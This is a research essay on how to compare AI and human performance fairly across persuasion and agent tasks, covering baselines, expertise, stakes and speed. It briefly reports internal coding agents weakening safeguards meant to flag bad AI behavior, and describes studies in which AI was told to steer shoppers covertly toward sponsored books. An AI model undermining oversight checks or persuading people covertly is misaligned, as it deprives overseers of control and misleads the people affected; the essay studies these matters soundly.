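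METR's practice of averaging only the successful times would be especially misleading for novices. Suppose ten of them have 30 minutes for a task. One finishes in 12 minutes and another in 24, while the other eight run out of time. The two successes average 18 minutes, which might be close to the professional time. A better measure gives every failure the full time limit, c:

average time up to c = [Σ min(Tᵢ, c)] / n

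Tᵢ is the time person i takes to succeed, and n is the number of people who started. The novices' average is (12 + 24 + 8 × 30) / 10 = 27.6 minutes. If nine of ten professionals finish in an average of 13 minutes and the tenth fails, the professionals' average is (9 × 13 + 30) / 10 = 14.7 minutes.

A novice who quits after two minutes should also be recorded as taking 30 minutes, because otherwise giving up would look like speed. The Kaplan–Meier method would overstate novices' performance here, because most people who abandon a programming task they don't understand would not have solved it in the next 20 minutes.

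Sometimes every novice will fail. When all n of them fail, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate is about 3/n, or about 5% if there are 60 novices. If the AI passes 95% of the time, its advantage over them is at least about 90 percentage points, ignoring the uncertainty in the AI's score. But if every novice scores zero, researchers can't tell which novices are better than others, so they should include some tasks that award points for partial progress.

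Much of this follows general advice on comparing people with AI. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and found widespread shortcomings. They recommend deciding which population the people should represent, keeping the human and AI tests comparable, and publishing details of recruitment and pay. Under STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, developers should also describe their human comparators. Without that description, a label such as "human performance: 72%" could refer to anyone from novices to specialists.

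### Tasks on which people with little training have done well

Some agent benchmarks already include people with little or no specialist training. The benchmarks' launch results show that a novice's disadvantage depends heavily on the kind of task.

| Benchmark | What the task involves | People tested | Human score | Best AI score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (2023) | Finding answers on the web and in files | Hired annotators | 92% | 15% |
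| WebArena (2023) | Using realistic copies of websites | Computer science graduate students | 78% | 14% |
| OSWorld (2024) | Using ordinary desktop software | Computer science students | 72% | 12% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Working out the rules of unfamiliar games | Members of the public | 100% | Under 1% |

The students who took the OSWorld test were only partly novices. They had not used the software before, but they were much more comfortable with computers than most people. The tasks were also short, typically taking the students about two minutes. A novice's success rate on a 20-minute version could be much lower.

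Unlike the others, the human score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that people could solve every game, not that every person solved all of them. The AI score also includes a penalty for using more moves than people needed. Subtracting the human score from the AI score therefore would not give an AI advantage in the sense used for pass rates.

AI has since caught up on some of these tasks. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, slightly above the 72% that students scored on the original. It also scored 67.3% on a corrected version of WebArena. On GAIA, OpenAI's deep research tool had already reached 67% by February 2025. Stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra have appeared since, so the benchmarks' launch scores are evidence of where people with little training used to outperform AI but may no longer do so.

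Earlier AI agents were particularly weak at tasks that required seeing and clicking. In 2025 METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. An AI with a two-hour horizon in programming would have had a horizon of about one to three minutes when using a desktop. Most adults, by contrast, can use a web page but can't write a program.

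The mix of tasks could therefore determine whether AI beats novices at all. Suppose AI passes 95% of short programming repairs and novices pass 2%, while on unfamiliar visual tasks AI passes 60% and novices pass 72%. AI then leads by 93 percentage points in programming and trails by 12 in visual tasks. On a test with equal numbers of each, AI leads by about 40 points on average, but with 10% programming and 90% visual tasks, it trails by about 1.5. The researchers have to choose the mix in advance and report each kind of task separately.

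### What would make expertise equal?

Nearly everyone has spent years persuading family, friends and colleagues, so even people with no training in persuasion have practice at it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, random laypeople were more than half as persuasive as the elite debaters. Someone who has never programmed, however, may achieve nothing on a programming task.

The label "novice" can therefore describe very different levels of skill. If a study uses novices in both domains, the two groups have equal formal training, but the lay persuaders are much closer to the experts in their field than the agent-task novices are to the experts in theirs. Three ways of matching people seem reasonable, and they can lead to different choices.

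Years of experience are the easiest to check. METR's baseliners had about five years on average and the debaters had nearly nine, so a researcher could recruit people with five to nine years in both fields. But a year of practice doesn't produce the same improvement in every field. The canvassers seem to have done no better than the selected laypeople, despite their long careers. Canvassers may improve less with practice than programmers do because they may never learn why someone said no, whereas programmers get a clear error message when their code fails.

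Pay is a rough measure of how much employers value a skill, but it also depends on how many people want the job and how profitable the industry is. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the canvassers more than four times as much per hour as the debaters, yet the debaters' estimated effect was slightly larger. The fees researchers pay to recruit busy people for an experiment are an especially poor guide to skill. If a study uses pay to measure skill, it should compare each person's usual earnings with those of others in the same occupation.

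Rank is closer to what most people mean by equal expertise, but the result depends on who is ranked. Among all adults, someone in the top tenth at persuasion is noticeably better than average, as the selected laypeople were, while someone in the top tenth at programming might have taken a single course. If only 3% of adults can repair a program, adults at the 50th and 90th percentiles both score zero on that task.

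Ranking people within their occupation avoids this problem. A typical working canvasser would correspond to a typical working programmer, and a world-champion debater to a winner of international programming contests. METR's baseliners are probably between those levels. Most attended leading universities, but METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The baseliners are therefore a better match for the canvassers than for the elite debaters, although a strong canvassing team would be a closer match still.

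Researchers also have to match how well people know the particular job. Kwa and colleagues gave a fault in METR's own code to someone who maintained that code and to an outside professional. The maintainer fixed it in five minutes, and the outsider took 81. On a harder problem, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the outsider spent 113 minutes and produced a solution that needed changes before METR could use it. The maintainers had years of relevant knowledge, which a job title would not show.

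In persuasion, the equivalent of a maintainer is someone the persuadee already knows, such as a family doctor or a long-serving union representative. A canvasser who meets a stranger is more like an outside contractor. The existing studies are fairly well matched here because the professionals in both domains start with little knowledge of the particular program or person. To stay matched, a study that used family doctors would also have to compare AI agents with maintainers.

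The best design would recruit novices from one common pool and professionals of similar rank within their occupations, then report the gap between the domains separately for each group. Suppose, as before, that AI's advantage over professionals is 3 points in persuasion and −5 points on 15-minute agent tasks, a gap of 8 points. If AI leads novices by 8 points in persuasion and passes 90% of the agent tasks while they pass 5%, the gap against novices is 8 − 85 = −77 points, so AI's advantage over them is far larger in agent tasks. Averaging the two gaps would give −34.5 points, which is far from both.

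## Making the stakes equal

A canvasser and a programmer with equally long tasks and equal rank in their occupations may still perform differently if one has more to gain. Stakes also include what the persuadee or client could lose and the harm an error could do. A fundraiser may earn a commission, the donor may regret the gift, and a lie about the charity may harm people outside the conversation. Raising one of these stakes does not change the others. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the best persuaders could win £1,000, while persuadees could lose at most £1.

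| What is at stake | Persuasion tests | Agent tests | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performer's pay | From a £10 prize to £140 an hour plus prizes | Contract pay plus bonuses for success and speed | Weak incentives lower the human result, which raises the AI advantage in that domain |
| Persuadee's or client's loss | Nothing, or a few pounds | Usually nothing | Low stakes probably enlarge AI's lead in persuasion; the effect on agent tasks is unclear |
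| Harm from errors | No penalty | No penalty beyond failing the task | Favors whichever performer takes more risks |

### Paying people to succeed

An AI doesn't work harder for a bonus, so pay changes its measured advantage only by changing how well the humans perform. Poorly paid crowd workers make AI look better at persuasion, which widens the gap between its advantage in persuasion and its advantage in agent tasks. Poorly motivated programmers make AI look better at agent tasks, which narrows that gap.

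Even the best persuasion study did not give all its experts the same incentives. Hackenburg and colleagues paid debaters a bonus for every conversation, which came to about £159 each, but paid canvassers none. A canvasser who did not expect to win one of the four prizes for top performers earned £140 an hour whether or not anyone changed their mind. This might help explain why the canvassers did no better than the selected laypeople, though each of the 19 canvassers had roughly a one in five chance of winning a prize. The human persuaders also did not become less effective as they held more conversations, which would be surprising if many had stopped trying.

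The bonuses that Kwa and colleagues paid could lead baseliners to abandon hard tasks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each solved task earns $60. A programmer stuck on a repair expects a 30% chance of solving it in the next two hours, so staying is worth $9 an hour in bonuses. A new one-hour task with a 60% chance of success is worth $36 an hour. The programmer should abandon the repair, and the researchers will record a failure that reflects the pay scheme more than the programmer's skill. Nobody appears to have measured how many of METR's baseliners gave up for this reason and how many could not do the task.

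A rule that treats both domains alike would have these parts:

- the same hourly rate for everyone, with no bonus for speed
- the same bonus for each success, using the pass-or-fail outcome chosen in advance
- a fixed list of tasks or persuadees, with the next one starting only when the time limit for the current one has passed

Under the last condition, quitting early gains nothing. Someone who is stuck keeps earning the hourly rate and may as well keep trying.

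Expected pay per hour is w + Bp / T, where w is the hourly rate, B is the bonus, p is the success rate and T is the time limit in hours. At £40 an hour, with a £20 bonus, a 50% success rate and a 45-minute limit, expected pay is about £53 an hour. If the researchers had not matched the tasks on difficulty and canvassers succeeded only 20% of the time, they would expect about £45 an hour for the same effort.

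Paying everyone the same cash rate works well for novices from a common pool. It may not work well for professionals, because £40 an hour could be double a canvasser's usual earnings and half a programmer's. Paying everyone the same multiple of their usual rate would probably equalize motivation better, but the cash bonuses would then differ. The researchers should choose between the two methods before recruiting.

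Neither version guarantees equal effort, since trying harder may help more in one domain than the other. Researchers can check by doubling the bonus for a random half of the performers. Suppose that raises the programmers' pass rate by 10 points and the canvassers' success rate by 1. AI's advantage then falls by 10 points in agent tasks and by 1 in persuasion, and the gap between the domains grows by 9. If neither rate changes, the original pay was probably enough.

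### Agreeing with a cause and acting on it

A persuadee gives up nothing by saying yes to a survey question. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both attitudes and actions in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that either promoted one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, or discussed a neutral topic. To sign a petition, they had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind it.

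The AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

Those correlations don't rule out a moderate link. With only 15 and 8 points, their 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8. Random error in each point also pulls a correlation toward zero.

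Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which let the AI mix all the others, added 23.7 points. The factual strategy is also the one the AI used when it beat debaters and canvassers on policy attitudes. Instructions chosen to shift attitude ratings may therefore be a poor choice for getting people to act, so researchers designing a matched study need to decide which outcome they are measuring before they write the instructions.

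The choice of participants also matters. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Firm opponents are very useful in a test of attitude change, but they may hardly act at all.

These experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI's lead over people shrinks when the outcome is an action. The best evidence on that is the £1 donation study, where the AI's effect on donations was about three times the canvassers', compared with less than twice for attitudes. However, the AI had different instructions for the two outcomes, and £1 is a small sum.

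In the first experiment, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues randomly gave participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4, any part of which they could donate. Talking to the persuasive AI raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus overall. Among people given £2 or £4, the increase was 12 pence, or about 4% of the bonus if equal numbers received each amount. The effect therefore grew roughly in proportion to the bonus. This is weak support for generalizing from £1 to £4, and almost no evidence about how people would treat £400 of their own savings.

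### A sponsored book or a dollar

Shopping experiments can also test real choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep from a catalog of real titles. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the titles to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, and others talked to one of five AI models.

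| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| AI told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| AI told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Chance would give 20%. Moving from a search page to a chat made no significant difference by itself, so the persuasion produced nearly all of the increase. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce it.

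Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues see this as a sign of real conviction, because people who had been steered toward a book valued it as much as people who had chosen more freely. It could also mean that few people cared much which book they got. In a pilot, almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2, so most participants would have lost less than $2 in value by getting the wrong book.

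The experiment therefore has two levels of stakes. Compared with the search page, the AI moved people by 39 points when they chose between two free books, but had no detectable effect when they chose between a book and a dollar. The AI wasn't told to make people refuse the dollar, so the second result doesn't show that it tried to persuade them and failed. A version in which the AI was told to make a sale would be more informative. So would one with human booksellers, since the experiment compared AI only with a search page and with other AI.

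After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants could choose again between their book and the dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a persuasive AI, and by 1.2 points in the search group. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book after talking to a persuasive AI gave it up once they knew which books were sponsored. This second choice is worth copying because it protects participants and shows how much of the persuasion depended on people not knowing about it.

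### Paid projects and real research

On the agent side, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to work for a paying client. It contains 240 projects, most of them past freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, game development and video production. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

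In October 2025 the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, about twice GPT-6 Astra's score. That is a very fast rise for work of this length, though the model still fails most projects.

These scores are not an AI advantage. The human deliverables are the standard the AI has to meet, so people score 100% by definition, and subtracting that from Claude Fable 5.2's score gives −59 points. But Mazeika and colleagues bought finished work that freelancers were willing to show, which leaves out projects that went wrong. If a second group of freelancers attempted the same projects and met the standard 60% of the time, the AI advantage would be −19 points.

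The stakes are also lower than the projects' prices suggest. The original freelancers had a client to satisfy and a reputation to protect, but no client was waiting for the AI's version. The evaluators had not paid for the work and lost nothing by accepting a bad design. A client who had spent $200 might be stricter, or might be more forgiving and ask for a correction. The benchmark can't show which, because the researchers left out projects that required dealing with other people.

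OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's own researchers hand to coding agents, so somebody does depend on the results. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human intervention finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work. They were 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

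*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) contrasts such data with benchmark-based forecasts. One extrapolation gave the best AI systems in September an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which would therefore be about 12 minutes on real tasks. When Naam matched the forecasts to the models in use, the ratio was 33. The 12-minute figure is consistent with the success rates in the longer bands. Moving from the shorter band to the longer one doubles the task length and lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.46, and extending that slope backward puts 80% success at around 17 minutes.

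High stakes could raise or lower these figures. A researcher with an important experiment may step in at the first sign of trouble, which counts against the agent even if it would have recovered. The same researcher may hand over only safe, routine work, which raises the success rate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement since March. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes researchers giving agents longer, more complex work between January and August. Harder tasks within each band would hide some of the progress.

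OpenAI's data also include no comparison with people. Some research tasks are impossible as assigned, and a human colleague might have failed many of the same ones. To measure any AI advantage over people, OpenAI would have to assign a random sample of its tasks to people and count their failures by the same rule.

### Putting a price on errors

A simple success rate counts all failures equally. An agent that leaves a broken program unchanged scores zero, and so does one that deletes the customer records while trying to repair it. The success rate can even miss harm. OpenAI said in an October report, which EconoTimes mentions, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad AI behavior. An agent could do that and still finish its assigned task.

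Persuasion tests have the same weakness, since they don't penalize false claims. In both domains, ignoring harm favors the bolder performer, whether human or AI.

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for each harmful error:

net score = success rate − k × rate of harmful errors

Here k is the number of successes a client would give up to avoid one harmful error. Suppose an AI succeeds 80% of the time and does harm 5% of the time, while professionals succeed 70% of the time and do harm 1% of the time. With k = 1 the AI leads by 6 points, and with k = 5 it trails by 10. The two are tied at k = 2.5.

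The researchers have to set k in advance, and it can differ between errors. A panel of people who hire both fundraisers and programmers could judge how serious a list of errors from both fields is, such as a false claim about a charity and a day of lost sales. All performers should know about the penalty. The AI's instructions should mention it, because otherwise only the humans would have a reason to be careful.

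### What researchers can't ask people to risk

Budget is the main limit on how much researchers can pay performers, but ethics sets a much tighter limit on what persuadees can lose. No ethics committee should approve an experiment that randomly assigns people to hear lies about their pension or to be talked out of surgery. Warning them beforehand that the advice may be false would remove the deception the study was meant to test, and telling them afterward would not restore any savings they lost. Hackenburg and colleagues name votes, large or recurring donations and public-health decisions as outcomes on which AI's persuasiveness might differ, and each raises a similar problem.

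Agent tasks are easier to reset than persuasion tasks. A researcher can copy a company's database, let an AI destroy the copy, and restore it in a minute. Nobody can restore a person's earlier state of mind that way after an AI has persuaded them.

Debriefing also conflicts with the long follow-ups needed to test lasting persuasion. If participants learn on the first day that a persuader was an AI with a fixed goal, a survey ten months later measures the combined effect of the persuasion and the debriefing. Delaying the debriefing until after the last survey avoids this, but the delay is hard to justify unless the arguments were accurate and the decision was small.

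High stakes are more acceptable when the persuader argues for something good for the persuadee. Researchers could randomly assign smokers to a human counselor or an AI, check the AI's claims for accuracy, and count how many in each group have quit a year later. This would test AI on a decision that matters to people. But most smokers who volunteer already want to quit, so researchers would learn little about persuading someone who has good reason to resist.

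### Low stakes for everyone, or modest stakes for everyone

The easier remedy is to lower the stakes in agent tasks to match ordinary persuasion experiments. Programmers and AI agents would work on copies of real systems, with no client, and the people being persuaded would rate policies on a scale. Most existing tests already work this way, so researchers could reuse them. The comparison would be fair at low stakes, but it wouldn't show whether AI's lead in persuasion holds when people have something to lose, or whether clients would trust an agent's work enough to use it.

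The other remedy is to put a modest amount of money at risk in both domains. Persuadees might earn £20 for an hour of unrelated work a week earlier, so that it feels like their own money, and then decide whether to give it to a charity. In the agent tasks, small organizations would each have £20 to spend on a repair to a copy of their website, and lose it if they accepted a repair that later failed. Both groups would consent to dealing with either a human or an AI. After the final measurement, the researchers would explain everything and refund anyone who wanted their money back. Announcing the refund in advance would remove the risk, so an ethics committee would have to agree to participants not being told about it beforehand.

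Researchers should randomly vary the amount at stake, perhaps between £1 and £20. Suppose the AI advantage in persuasion falls from 15 points at £1 to 9 at £20, while in agent tasks it falls from −5 to −8. The gap between the domains then shrinks from 20 points to 17, which shows that higher stakes narrow it slightly within that range. The researchers still couldn't extrapolate to £2,000, because people deciding about that much money consult their families and take a week to decide.

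Some evidence above that level may come from experiments that businesses run on their own customers. The Chinese lender that randomly assigned overdue debts to human or AI callers tested persuasion with real money at stake for both lender and borrower. Companies could test agents the same way on paid projects. But the customers may not have agreed to take part, and a company can choose which results to publish.

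## Speed, tools and time budgets

An AI and a professional can have tasks of equal length, stakes and rank within their occupations, and still produce very different amounts of work. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI beat coached debaters, but it only tied with them when it had to write at human speed and length. Whether AI beats elite debaters therefore depends on whether the test imposes those limits.

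An AI's speed matters much less in agent tests than in persuasion tests. METR asks its human baseliners to finish as quickly as possible, but an AI's time horizon doesn't depend on how long the AI takes. Kwa and colleagues also gave each AI enough tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) for its success rate to level off (METR, 2026). A fast AI can fit more arguments into a 14-minute chat, but it gets no extra credit for repairing a program in five minutes instead of fifty.

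### Should a fair test slow the AI down?

The main argument against slowing the AI down is that nobody would do so in practice. A charity choosing between canvassers and an AI wants to know which raises more money, and the AI it used would run at full speed. Speed is also part of human skill. Debaters train to produce a lot of evidence quickly, and no researcher comparing them with laypeople would make them type at a layperson's pace.

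A speed limit can also unintentionally handicap an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues drew each delay at random from a distribution centered on the debaters' typical reply time of 92 seconds. A debater can use that time to think about what to say, but an AI that only waits gains nothing from it. A fairer limit would let the AI plan its reply or check a fact while it waits.

The argument for slowing the AI down is that a comparison of skill has to hold output constant. If one persuader writes 1,900 words and another writes 280, the result doesn't show which of them chooses better arguments. Debating competitions give both sides the same speaking time for this reason.

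Testing an AI at full speed doesn't always reflect practical use. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* cites early evidence that the most persuasive conversations, which are long and dense with information, may be the hardest to get people to have outside an experiment. Paid survey participants may read 300-word messages that a voter would ignore on a phone. Results from tests with short messages could be a better guide for a campaign that texts voters.

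Both arguments are sound, but they justify different measurements. Testing an AI at its natural speed measures how much it would persuade people under the conditions tested, while equalizing output helps show how much of that effect comes from better wording rather than more text.

### Equal messages are not equal output

Even the speed-limited test did not quite equalize output. Persuadees stayed in the chat longer with the AI than with the debaters. Multiplying average message length by average number of turns gives a rough total output for each persuader.

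| Persuader | Words per message | Turns | Words per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | 6.5 | About 1,900 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 6.4 | About 350 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | About 280 |

The limited AI wrote roughly a quarter more than the debaters but only tied with them, so the debaters might have been slightly ahead if both had written the same total number of words. But keeping someone in a conversation is arguably part of persuading them, and a cap on total words would stop the AI from benefiting from longer conversations.

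A cap on total words lets persuaders decide how many facts to fit into 50 words, which is one of the skills the test is meant to measure. Equalizing the number of factual claims would go too far because it would remove that decision. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

### Applying the same rule to agents

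If a study limits the AI's output in persuasion, it has to do the same in agent tasks, where matching a human's output is very different from matching a human's time. Suppose a professional repairs a program in 45 minutes and runs it 30 times, while an AI agent stops after 6 minutes and 80 runs. With equal time, the agent has another 39 minutes to check its work or start again, which should raise its success rate. Limiting it to equal output stops it after 30 runs, which will probably lower its success rate if it relies on trial and error.

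Extra time is especially useful to an agent because the agent can make several fresh attempts and use an automatic test to find out which one worked. A persuader can make only one fresh attempt with each person.

Using different rules in the two domains would distort the gap between the AI's advantage in persuasion and its advantage in agent tasks. Suppose limits on output reduce the advantage from 4 points to 0 in persuasion and from −5 to −10 in agent tasks. The gap is then 9 points at natural speed and 10 points at equal output. It would appear to be 14 points if the researchers limited the AI only in agent tasks, and 5 points if they limited it only in persuasion.

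AI isn't always faster than humans. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on a set of benchmarks and more than four minutes to begin a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues' software ended any chat in which one side was inactive for four minutes, so at that pace the chat would have ended before the model sent its first message. The model could probably reply sooner if it reasoned less, but its arguments might then be worse. A persuasion study therefore has to report how much reasoning it allowed, and an agent test of the same model should use the same setting.

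### Agent studies with similar budgets

On RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of AI research tasks, AI agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had more time. METR calls this a "tortoise-hare" pattern. A study that tested only one time budget could have found either side ahead, depending on the budget.

Newer models seem to make better use of long budgets. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip used to train AI, within a limit of 120 hours of calendar time. After 30 hours of computing, 21% of runs by GPT-5 were still improving their result, compared with 43% of runs by the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

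The experts and the AI models described one experiment at a time to a separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the results without knowing whether a human or an AI had designed the experiment. This removed any advantage from writing code quickly. It is agent research's closest equivalent to making a persuasive AI write at human speed.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

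compute multiplier = computing used by the expert / computing used by the AI

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the AI needs 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means matching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. AI can therefore outperform experts even when it can't run more experiments at once or write its own code faster.

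The expert result for each task was the best of at least two attempts, while the AI result was an average over six, which favored the humans. The experts also had 4 to 16 paid hours to read about the field beforehand. But an AI can think for 120 hours without sleeping. An average expert run cost $9,123, including a salary of $119 an hour, so that amount would cover at most about 76 hours of work. The limits applied to computing and calendar time, not to how much text the AI could generate while planning.

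Running more experiments doesn't necessarily help. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own code, it did about three times as many training runs as it did through the separate coder, on the same computing budget, but its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 through the coder.

The age of the models also affects this comparison. The newest Claude model in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of only 0.14 on four of the eight research tasks, and Opus 4.8 had 0.84 on all eight. A model of Opus 4.6's generation therefore probably trailed the best experts in research, even though the speed-limited AI tied with elite debaters in persuasion. Opus 5.5 has since overtaken the research experts, but no model that new has been tested on persuasion with a speed limit.

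### When the human comparators also use AI

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) gave the human side an AI assistant in *AppSci-Bench*. Each task was to build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks supplier invoices or helps bank customers. The builder had to interview a client, played by a language model, who gave details only when asked. Two people attempted each of seven tasks with a soft limit of four hours, and they could use Claude Opus 4.8 through the coding program Claude Code. The AI builder was also Opus 4.8, working alone for up to three hours.

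| What the agent had to do | Two human attempts, with AI help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Check invoices | 99, 99 | 72 |
| Summarize customer calls | 45, 74 | 64 |
| Find policy violations | 43, 66 | 35 |
| Make slides | 43, 64 | 70 |
| Serve airline customers | 56, 68 | 61 |
| Answer questions from customer records | 51, 70 | 65 |
| Serve bank customers | 9, 21 | 9 |

The people scored about 58 out of 100 on average, and the AI about 54. That difference could easily be chance, because only two people did each task and their scores on the same task differed by as much as 29 points. The AI's scores are also averages over only the builds that produced a working agent, so failed builds did not lower them.

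The comparison measures what people add to an AI, not how well they would do without one. They may have contributed partly by interviewing the client better, since they obtained 83% of the client's requirements and Opus 4.8 alone obtained 59%. Without an assistant, some might not have finished in four hours, so the AI advantage over unaided people could be much larger than −4 points.

The two sides also used different tools. The people had Claude Code, while the AI had a simpler program built for the benchmark. The choice of program can affect scores a lot. A separate test scored each model on the worst of three builds. When told to test and improve its work, Claude Opus 5 got 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in the benchmark's program. Without those instructions, it did slightly better in the benchmark's program (55.7% against 51.7%). Claude Code also didn't have the benchmark program's limits,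 so better tools don't explain the whole difference.

### Reporting two versions

Because neither rule is right for every purpose, researchers should report each comparison twice, using the same pair of rules in both domains.

| | Natural speed | Equal output |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No limit on message length or reply speed; humans may use their own prepared notes | The same total words per conversation and the same average reply time; the AI may think while it waits |
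| Agent tasks | Each side works at its own pace, with its usual tools, until the time limit | The same active time, tools and number of program runs |

The limits for the equal-output version, such as 280 words per conversation and 30 program runs, should be based on the professionals' results in a pretest. Everyone, including the AI, should be told the limits and the scoring rule in advance. METR points out that people plan differently for a day of work than for a week, and a persuader with 280 words would presumably choose different arguments from one with 1,900.

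If AI's advantage is larger in persuasion than in agent tasks at natural speed but not at equal output, the difference probably comes mostly from the amount of text the AI produces. If the advantage is larger in persuasion under both conditions, speed is not the main explanation.

Cost is worth reporting when comparing AI with humans, and METR (2026) has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which humans become more cost-effective than AI. But equal spending is a poor rule for matching persuasion with agency, because money buys different things in the two domains. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, an average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so the price of one expert run would pay for 32 AI runs, and the researchers could keep the best one. In persuasion, the same money would mostly pay for reaching more people.

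### Keeping AI out of the human results

A ban on AI can change who takes part in a study, and those who still accept it may not be typical professionals. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many more software developers were declining to join METR's study because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of them.

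Allowing AI creates a different problem, because people's results then depend on which assistant they use. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active time to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. If METR timed its baseliners with the newer assistant, an eight-hour task could become a 4.4-hour task, and an AI's time horizon would shrink even if its performance did not change. Becker and colleagues found that timing is also less reliable when people run several AI agents at once.

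The best solution is to recruit professionals who agree to work either with or without AI, and assign them at random. Comparing the AI alone with the unaided group measures the AI's advantage. Comparing it with the second group, who all use the same named version of an assistant, tests whether a person still adds anything. Researchers should report how many people withdraw after learning their group, in case the ban on AI drives away the best professionals.

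The unaided group needs supervision. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled pasting, but a persuader could still read a chatbot's answer from a phone and retype it. A supervised room is the surest safeguard. For people working at home, a second camera can show the desk, and a keystroke record can show steady typing with few pauses or corrections, which may indicate copying. A fluent typist may produce a similar record, so researchers should review the video before deciding whether to exclude someone.

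Programmers need a computer with AI code suggestions switched off and a search tool that does not show AI-written answers, so they don't use AI by accident. Researchers can also add an instruction to the task's text, invisible on screen, for any chatbot to include an odd but harmless phrase in its answer. This catches only people who copy the whole text into a chatbot, and a capable AI may ignore the instruction.

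Close supervision could affect performance. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR's baseliners worked under persistent scrutiny. If programmers work on camera while canvassers chat unobserved at home, any loss of concentration from being watched will affect only the agency comparison, so both groups need the same supervision.

Afterwards, researchers should ask everyone in confidence whether they used AI, and guarantee their pay whatever they answer. They should then publish the AI advantage both with and without the people who admitted using AI or were caught using it. If 5 of 50 canvassers had used a chatbot and were 6 points more persuasive as a result, the human average would be 0.6 points too high.

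## Putting both results on one scale, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the example

Even if two experiments match on length, expertise, stakes and speed, the persuasion experiment measures points of attitude change and the agency experiment measures a pass rate. Both run from 0 to 100, but they are different units, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other.

Subtracting a lead in pass rate from a lead in agreement doesn't reliably show where an AI's advantage is larger, because the result depends on the agreement scale the researchers chose. Suppose an AI beats professional canvassers by 5.9 points on a 100-point agreement scale and professional programmers by 17 points of pass rate. The gap is −11.1. On a scale from 0 to 10, the same conversations would give a lead of 0.59 and a gap of −16.4. Researchers can't choose the width of a pass rate in this way, because it counts whole tasks.

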